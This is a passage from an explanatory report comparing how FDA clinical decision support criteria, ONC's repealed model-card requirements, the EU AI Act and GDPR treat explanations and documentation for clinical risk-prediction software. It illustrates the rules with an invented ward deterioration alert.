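|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decision | Age, diagnoses, one creatinine, one blood pressure | Risk of death within a year, to plan follow-up | FDA would probably not enforce device rules if doctors can review the basis |
| Urgent alert | The same values | Deterioration within 24 hours | Device |
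| With a signal feature | The same values and heart rate variability | Either of the above | Device |
| Coded history | Nine years of diagnosis codes | Emergency readmission within a year | Uncertain, and depends mainly on the explanation |

The slow version resembles FDA's example of a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such a score would normally fail Criterion 3 because it gives one specific output, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The developer therefore relies on an FDA policy, which is less secure than an exemption in the law.

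FDA treats the same cardiovascular score as a device it intends to oversee if the score predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Its listed devices also include alerts for sepsis and stroke, and software that detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. The urgent version of the invented model clearly belongs in this group, as does eCARTv5, whose clearance relied on evidence of accuracy that an explanation could not have replaced.

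Using heart rate variability as an input makes the model a device, even when the decision is not urgent. One FDA example is software that analyses five successive intervals between heartbeats and recommends follow-up testing if the rhythm seems irregular. The invented patient's variability of 14 milliseconds also came from five intervals. Criterion 1 concerns the input, so it doesn't matter that a doctor could check the formula on paper or that the rest of the model might be a short point score.

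The result may differ if a person interprets the signal first. FDA counts an ECG report with a professional's description of an abnormal rhythm as medical information. Software that adds up 2HELPS2B points from an EEG reader's written findings would therefore probably meet Criterion 1, while software that detects the same patterns in the EEG itself would not. The scoring software could still be a device because decisions about seizures in intensive care are often urgent.

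Diagnosis codes are medical information, and a prediction about the coming year leaves doctors time to review it. The difficulty for the coded-history version is showing them the basis for its output. FDA expects users to be able to understand what the inputs mean, as they can with "type 2 diabetes with low blood sugar" but not with the fifth number of an embedding. The inputs' relevance also matters. FDA's cardiovascular score becomes a device if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to its recommendation. A developer could defend the relevance of each of a dozen diagnoses, but would struggle to do so for every code in BERT-LER's vocabulary. Small, readable models for decisions that aren't urgent can therefore meet these criteria more easily, although the criteria don't mention transparent models.

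### Documentation in US record software

ONC's certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC (2025) reports that 96% of US hospitals had certified record software in 2021, so a certification rule affects nearly all of them.

Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required this software to provide 31 "source attributes" for every predictive tool it offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal, summarises them. They include who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how its developers validated it and plan to maintain it. People often call such a list a model card or compare it to a nutrition label.

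For the invented model, the list might show that the developers trained it on 50,000 admissions and left out patients on dialysis. That would help a doctor on the dialysis unit, and it resembles what the Dutch clinicians wanted to know. But the list is the same for every patient, so it would not show why this patient's risk is 27%.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell hospital leaders and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed abolishing the source attribute requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

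ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still removed the model card requirements, as proposed. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule ends the requirements to display source attributes, to manage the risks of predictive tools, and to keep the source attributes and risk management up to date.

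According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not bedside clinicians. This is a strong objection to ONC's first reason. Clinicians don't need 31 facts about a model's development while treating a patient, but a committee needs them before it buys the software and after each update. Counting the clinicians who opened the cards therefore measures use by the wrong group. It would be better to know how often committees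 used the lists and whether they rejected any tools as a result.

ONC's third reason is sound for the urgent alert and the version with heart rate variability, because FDA reviews them as devices. It is much weaker for the slow version and the coded history, which may never go through such a review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal protection for these tools. That is slightly too pessimistic, because a developer who relies on Criterion 4 still needs to describe the model's data, method and validation, although FDA does not check this before the software goes on sale. The discrimination rule also becomes harder to apply without the source attributes, which ONC itself had recommended as information that could help clinicians comply with it.

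Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, do their own monitoring of the tools, and record how often staff override them. To show why such records are useful, it cites a Medicare trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. A model card or an explanation of a single case would not have shown how often clinicians approved requests that the AI had not.

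### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as emergency patient triage.

EU device law has no equivalent of Criterion 4. Its definition of a device includes software intended for prediction and prognosis, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment. All four versions of the invented model would therefore probably be high-risk devices in the EU, including the two that might avoid FDA review. Neither a good explanation nor the absence of an ECG would change this.

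Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups of patients. Much of this resembles the US source attributes. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable", which suggests that a system need not be able to explain single predictions. But Article 13 could be read more strictly, because a hospital may be unable to interpret an opaque model's output without such explanations. Until courts or official standards settle the question, a developer can't be sure that a risk score with good instructions but no explanation is enough.

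Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. FDA gives this tendency as a reason to review software used for urgent decisions, while Article 14 requires systems to be designed to help staff resist it.

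In the EU AI Act, only Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation. It applies when a hospital bases a decision on the system's output, the decision significantly affects a patient, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

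Suppose triage software in the emergency department ranked the invented patient as less urgent, and she waited four hours as a result. She could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If the alert on her ward then failed to fire that night, which could be more dangerous, she probably could not ask for one, because a ward alert is a medical device and arguably not an emergency triage system.

Article 86 entitles the patient to an explanation of the decision as well as of the software's role in it, so a SHAP chart alone would not be enough. A better answer would be: "The software placed you in the third of five groups, mainly because your oxygen level was normal. The nurse saw no reason to change this." The hospital has to provide the second sentence itself, which it can do only if someone recorded what the nurse decided and why.

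### Later dates and a pending reform

None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The general starting date had been August 2026.

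The date for Article 86 is less clear. Patients probably can't use the right it gives them before December 2027, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the amendments postpone the rules that define these. The right may already exist on paper, since the postponed rules are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth.

Another exception covers products already on sale. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new requirements start to apply to it, the developer can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A version of the invented model that reached the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires. The exception may also discourage developers from improving old models if they fear that an improvement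 would count as a significant change.

A separate reform could remove medical devices from much of the Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's medical device laws, and the proposal is still pending. One change would move these laws from section A to section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The July amendments already did this for machinery. According to Cuatrecasas, most of the Act therefore no longer applies directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must instead write the requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules. The European Parliament had wanted to do the same for all the product laws, but the final text did so only for machinery.

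If the Commission's proposal passes, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to the invented ward alert. Similar duties could be added to the device rules, but later decisions would determine their wording and date. The proposal would also change how software is assigned to risk classes. Some programs could move to a class that needs no outside assessment, and would therefore no longer count as high-risk devices.

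### What data protection law adds

European patients already have one right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person significantly affected by a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right in two cases about credit scores.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different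 result might be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

Information about how different data would have changed the result is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the invented patient, it could read, "At 18 breaths per minute instead of 24, the software would not have raised an alert." A reader is less likely to mistake this for treatment advice when a patient asks weeks later why something happened. The word "actually" brings the ruling closer than any of the other rules to requiring faithfulness, because an account that sounds sensible but does not match the model's calculation would not describe what the software did with the patient's data.

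The right will rarely apply on a ward, because a doctor usually makes the decision. The other case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, extends the right a little. In December 2023, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to hospitals, because a doctor can examine the patient, while a lender may know little about an applicant except the score. The right would most likely apply to software that calls the rapid response team without a person's approval. If a patient's score stays just below the threshold, the team doesn't come, and no person has made that decision.

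### One prediction or the whole model

Each rule serves a different reader, which largely determines the kind of information it requires.

| Rule | Reader | About one prediction | About the model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's Criterion 4 | Health professional | Yes, including key variables and missing data | Yes | Applies to software that stays outside device regulation |
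| ONC's source attributes | Clinicians and hospital committees | No | Yes | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital | Only a description of any explanation function, on the narrower reading | Yes | From August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who supervise the system | Staff must be able to interpret the output | Yes, its abilities and limits | From August 2028 for medical devices |
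| AI Act, Article 86 | Patient | Yes, as part of the decision | No | Probably from December 2027, for Annex III only |
| GDPR | Patient | Yes | Only as far as it helps to explain the result | Applies to automated decisions |

Urgent ward alerts are the most studied use of explanations for record data, but none of these rules clearly requires them to give a reason for each prediction. In the US, the FDA reviews the alert as a device, and an explanation cannot replace that review. In the EU, the hospital will receive instructions, but the patient probably has no right to an explanation if a doctor made the decision. A hospital that wants staff to see why an alert fired, or wants proof that the displayed reasons are faithful to the model, has to write that into the contract.
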